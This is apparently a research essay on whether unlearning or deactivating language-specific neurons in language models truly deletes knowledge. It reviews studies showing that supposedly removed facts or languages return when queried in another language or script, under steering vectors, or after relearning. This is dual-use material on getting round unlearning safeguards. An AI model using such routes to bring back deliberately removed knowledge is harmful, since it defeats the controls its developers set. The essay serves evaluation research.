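| Han and colleagues | General language neurons off | Correct physical explanation | Errors of grammar and word form | One example, in English |

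## Does surviving comprehension prove that the knowledge was kept?

Suppose that someone ran the missing translation test and got a clean result. With its Chinese neurons off, the model translates Chinese into English almost as well as before but writes no usable Chinese. It would be natural to conclude that the model still knows Chinese and has only lost its means of writing it. The argument has four steps:

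1. With the neurons off, the model's answers depend on the meaning of Chinese text.
2. A model can use the meaning of Chinese text only if it holds knowledge of Chinese.
3. The intervention therefore did not delete the model's knowledge of Chinese.
4. The model therefore fails to write Chinese only because the intervention blocks its output.

Experiments can show that the answers depend on meaning if they rule out guesses from names and familiar words. Using the meaning almost certainly takes knowledge, although some of it may be knowledge of a related language. But the rest of the argument treats knowledge of Chinese as a single thing that a model either has or lacks. If reading requires only part of that knowledge, an intervention could delete the rest without affecting the test.

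### Knowledge that reading does not need

German has six words for "the": *der*, *die*, *das*, *den*, *dem* and *des*. A model that treats them all alike can still follow most German sentences, but to write German it has to choose among them, which requires knowing the noun's gender, number and role in the sentence. If an intervention deleted only the model's knowledge of the gender of German nouns, the model would still translate well from German, but its own German would be full of wrong articles. Similarly, a reader of Chinese can mostly ignore the measure words that stand between a number and a noun, but a writer has to choose the right one.

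The difference can be put in terms of information. Reading maps a word W to a meaning M, and several words can share a meaning. What a writer needs beyond the meaning is the conditional entropy

H(W | M) = −Σ p(w, m) log₂ p(w | m),

where the sum runs over all pairs of words and meanings. If the six German articles were equally likely, choosing the right one would take log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A model could pass many reading tests with none of this information. Its failure to write correctly would then be a partial deletion, not blocked expression.

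The argument works better for individual words. The character 山 means "mountain", and a model might use some neurons to get from the character to the meaning and others to get from the meaning to the character. Without the second set, the model could not write 山. But it could still get from 山 to its meaning, so it would still hold the connection in a form that its other parts could use. If tests show that a model still understands a word, that is good evidence that its knowledge of the word was not deleted.

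### Vocabulary, grammar and facts

Most reading tests examine vocabulary more thoroughly than grammar. In the German sentence *Den Hund beißt der Mann*, the articles show that the man bites the dog, although the dog comes first. A model that retained the vocabulary but lost the case forms would probably interpret the sentence as the dog biting the man. It would still interpret most ordinary sentences correctly, because word order and general knowledge usually lead to the same reading as the case forms. A model can therefore score high on ordinary passages even after losing much of its grammar.

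Reading tests are even less informative about facts that the model learned through the language, because the passage supplies the facts needed to answer. Such facts can be closely tied to the language the model learned them in. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on news articles with false details planted in one of nine languages. Details planted in Hausa appeared in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions, but in far fewer answers to questions in other languages.

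Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much larger scale in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They taught three families of models a set of facts in one language at a time. Then, using 174 combinations of language and script, they measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers when the question, the answer or both were in another language.

| Language of the question | Language of the answer | Average gain in probability from learning the facts |
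|---|---|---|
| The one used to teach the fact | The one used to teach the fact | 0.82 |
| Another | The one used to teach the fact | 0.47 |
| Another | Another | 0.09 |

The models could often retrieve a fact when questioned in a new language, but they assigned low probability to the answer in that language. Some of the drop in probability may come from scoring each answer against a fixed wording.

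Xiang and colleagues found the same gap in free answers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts in English and asked about them in German. Its German answers scored 11 out of 100 on a measure of whether the answer had the right meaning. When they told it to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. Nobody had removed anything from this model, so it may never have learned to state those facts in German.

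Answering in another language does not always help. Shao and colleagues taught a model the same facts in all ten languages they studied, then made it unlearn some of them. Requiring an answer in a different language from the question lowered the average score (from 0 to 1) on the unlearned facts from 0.066 to 0.024. It also lowered scores on facts they had tried to preserve, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of switching languages. An English answer is a good test of comprehension only if the model could give one before the language was removed.

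### When comprehension fails

Failed comprehension does not prove that the knowledge was deleted, either. Damage on the input side may stop Chinese text from reaching the shared space while leaving the knowledge intact. Experimenters could check this by asking the model, in English, for the Chinese word for "mountain" or about an event it learned of mainly from Chinese sources. Correct answers would show that the model could still reach the knowledge from English, even though it no longer could from Chinese text.

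One example from Skow and colleagues concerns a single fact, the genre in which an invented author writes. They trained a model to forget it using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. Anyone who tested only in Latin letters would have concluded that the model had lost the fact.

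A model can also appear to have forgotten something because it answers in an unexpected language. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2 on personal details of 40 invented people in five languages, then used English text to make it forget some of those details. When asked about the details it was meant to forget in English, German, Korean or Russian, it never gave an answer that exactly matched the reference. It also scored close to zero on the details that the researchers wanted to keep. But it had switched to Chinese for nearly all its answers, and their content suggested that it had retained the information. When asked in Chinese, it still answered 64% of the questions about the supposedly forgotten details exactly right.

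### Probing, steering and relearning

Passing or failing a reading test is not enough to establish whether a model kept the knowledge, so researchers need evidence from inside the model or from further training. The main hypotheses predict different results for a model whose Chinese neurons are turned off.

| Test | Deletion | Blocked expression | Input-side damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder recovers the meaning of Chinese text from the middle layers | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
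| A fixed vector restores relevant Chinese writing from English prompts | Fails | Succeeds | Hardly needed for short texts |
| The model relearns Chinese with the neurons still off | About as slowly as a model that never learned it | Faster | Faster |

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to recover some property from a model's hidden vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned the task itself, since a decoder trained on enough pairs of Chinese and English words could learn which words match. Researchers therefore need to test it on words outside its training data, and to train the same decoder on a model that never learned Chinese. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a different decoder or layer might have worked.

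Successful steering can be stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself has to produce the answer. Adding the same vector for every prompt might make the model write Chinese, but it cannot supply the Chinese word for "mountain" in one prompt and "river" in the next. If the Chinese text is relevant to each prompt, the model must be drawing on knowledge it still held. If steering fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or strength.

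Relearning tests measure how much faster a model regains an ability than a comparable model acquires it for the first time. The saving is

S = 1 − T_removed / T_new,

where each T is the number of training steps needed to reach a chosen score. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used this kind of comparison for the ability to write stories with plot twists. The control was a model that had seen no such stories in its original training.

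Deactivated neurons must stay at zero during retraining, or the original ability returns at once. The control model also needs comparable vectors for Chinese tokens, because deactivation leaves these vectors intact and they could account for much of the faster relearning. Even then, fast relearning shows only that the weights contain something useful for further training. The model may be unable to use it without that training, in which case it has not kept the knowledge in the sense that matters here.

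### Languages that models lost and relearned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a relearning test on a whole language. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to imitate the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became almost identical on English and Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the model previously trained on it improved much faster.

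The researchers also trained a new network from random weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the advantage of the model that once knew Korean must have come from its weights. A model can therefore fail like one that never learned a language and still have a head start in learning it. This doesn't show that the model could still understand Korean, because the new training may have repaired connections that had actually been broken.

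The head start can also be small. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses speech recognition models to simulate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. Each model learned to transcribe one language, such as German, and then trained only on another, such as French. Within 4,000 updates on the new language, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. Accuracy was 25.4% when the researchers shuffled the audio inputs, so the model was no longer getting anything useful from the sound.

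That score may exaggerate the loss. Plantinga and colleagues obtained it by connecting the changed audio-processing half of the model to the original German text-producing half, which may not have been able to decode the changed half's output. Probes found traces of German sounds, mainly in the earliest layers. The model also relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than models trained first on English. Most of the reduction therefore came from early training on German specifically, rather than on any second language.

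A saving of 14% means that relearning still took most of the work, and the model had kept clues to German sounds but not a usable command of German. Studies of people suggest a similar division. Korean adoptees in Sweden had an advantage in hearing Korean sound contrasts but were worse than other Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar. Researchers who find a remaining trace should therefore specify what kind of knowledge remains. Both relearning experiments caused the loss through further training, so neither shows how quickly a model would relearn a language after deactivation.

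### The closest worked case: facts about invented authors

Xiang and colleagues give the most complete example of an ability that seems lost but returns under steering. They removed facts rather than a language, and worked in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Their models learned the answers to 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, then unlearned the answers about two of them. In Qwen, unlearning in English lowered the score on English questions about those two from 93 to about 3.

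Much less had changed inside the model. In the early and middle layers, an English question and its translations remained about as similar to each other as before, and the difference appeared in the later layers. Another analysis fits this pattern less well, since for Chinese questions the vectors before and after unlearning had clearly separated by layer 10 of Qwen. Xiang and colleagues also warn that similar vectors do not prove that the model is retrieving the same fact.

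The steering result is stronger evidence that the facts remained. Steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The steering direction came from English questions about other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing answers. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. The English-derived direction also restored some answers in the other four languages.

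These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the steering strength using the same questions they used to measure recovery. They wanted to find how much an attacker could recover in the worst case. The facts that Qwen did not recover may be gone, or steering along a single direction may be too crude to recover them.

### From facts to a language

This result is also a reason for caution when interpreting a model's outputs after a language is removed. The obstacle to an answer can lie mainly in the late layers, as it would if the removal had blocked output in that language without erasing the knowledge.

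The evidence that a single vector can recover unlearned answers applies less well to deactivated neurons. Training a model to say "I don't know" gives every unlearned question the same new response, which a single vector might reverse. Other unlearning methods that did not teach this reply gave similar results, so the reply cannot be the whole explanation. But all these methods trained the model away from certain answers, whereas deactivation involves no training and removes the separate contributions of thousands of neurons.

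Whether one vector could replace those contributions depends on what the neurons were doing. Their total contribution to a layer can be split in two:

Σ nᵢwᵢ = Σ n̄ᵢwᵢ + Σ (nᵢ − n̄ᵢ)wᵢ,

where n̄ᵢ is the average activation of neuron i on Chinese text. The average part is the same for every token, so it can signal that the text should be Chinese but not which word comes next. The varying part can help to choose the word. If restoring only the average were enough to bring back good Chinese, the neurons would have served mainly to select the language.

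Mondal and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1. When they fixed its Chinese neurons at their average values, the model gave even fewer exact answers to Chinese reading questions than when they set the neurons to zero. The neurons may carry information about particular words, or holding them all constant may itself disrupt the model. Either way, the result casts doubt on whether one fixed vector would undo deactivation as well as it undid unlearning in Gemma.

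The two kinds of knowledge also differ in size and in when the model learns them. Xiang and colleagues removed the answers to 40 questions, which the model had learned late in training, and they caution that the results might differ for larger removals or for facts from the original training. A language involves many thousands of words and constructions that a model learns from the start.

### Facts removed in one language and available in another

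Other studies of fact unlearning also suggest that a model's failure to answer in one language is poor evidence that the knowledge was deleted. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly affects the language in which it is done, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the pair of languages. When Qwen had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning them in English left its Chinese score unchanged on average. When it had learned them in Turkish, unlearning them in English cut its Turkish score from 99 to about 44, even though it had scored only 11 on the English questions beforehand. The English questions evidently reached some of the same knowledge, although the model could rarely answer them.

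Skow and colleagues compared unlearned models with models that had never learned the facts. One common method removed all of the advantage of having learned the facts when questions and answers were in the language used to teach them. When both were in another language, it removed only 64% of that advantage, and only 25% in the worst language. Another method removed 110% on average, so its models gave the correct answers less probability than models that had never learned the facts. This is better evidence of suppression or damage than of clean deletion.

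Lu and Koehn found that unlearning false details only in the original language made them appear 97% less often in that language but 11% more often in English. Unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all of them in every language tested.

Forgetting can also spread beyond the target language. Shao and colleagues tried six methods of making a model forget facts in one language while keeping them in nine others, and all six failed. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answers, scores in the other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.18 or less. Part of this was general damage, because scores on similar facts that the model should have kept in those languages fell from 0.80 to between 0.16 and 0.35. A loss in every language therefore does not prove deletion either.

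### The case for real deletion

Some experiments seem to remove knowledge itself. Lizzo and Heck (*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026) looked for directions in a model's weights that carried a set of facts in several languages at once. Removing these shared directions made the model fail on those facts in every language, while its general abilities largely survived. Removing what remained that was specific to one language affected mainly that language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same contrast.

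Lizzo and Heck tested their own method and counted forgetting as successful when a statistical test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that a fact is gone. An earlier result agrees with theirs but covers only one concept. In *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal* (2024), an edit aimed at the English concept "dog" also stopped a Llama model from completing descriptions of a dog in French and German.

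The best evidence that switching off neurons can delete a whole language comes from Shilov and colleagues, who confined Spanish to reserved parts of a small model during training. A high loss on Spanish might only reflect very low probabilities for Spanish tokens, so after switching off the reserved parts, they fitted a constant correction to each token's score. This would have restored a model that still ranked Spanish words correctly but gave them all too little probability. Their model did not recover, and its corrected loss was close to that of a model trained without any Spanish.

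They also left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and estimated how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With 144 million unlabelled tokens, the model, tested without the correction, did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. This makes a simple form of blocked expression unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the model could still understand some Spanish. The correction cannot fix a more complicated failure to choose words, and the model's token vectors, which had also been trained on Spanish text, were not removed. The relearning test in the same work was on biology, not Spanish.

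Lee and colleagues used a different method of deletion. They suppressed Korean with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a new network with random weights to imitate the suppressed model. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They could also use less compute, with less thorough deletion, by adding noise to the old weights instead of replacing them completely. More noise made relearning slower, which suggests that deletion is a matter of degree.

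Both successes depended on conditions that ordinary deactivation lacks. Shilov and colleagues controlled where the model stored Spanish from the beginning, and Lee and colleagues replaced or heavily damaged the weights. Researchers who search an already trained model for Chinese neurons do neither, so they have less reason to expect that the neurons they find contain all of the model's knowledge of Chinese.

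A language is also harder to delete through the shared space than a fact is. Removing an invented author's birthplace from that space can make the fact unavailable in every language with little other damage, but removing the concept of a mountain would damage English as much as Chinese. An intervention that deletes Chinese and spares English has to break the connections between Chinese words and shared concepts in both directions, along with the grammar that only Chinese uses. If the model still understands Chinese words, the connections from those words to their meanings have survived.
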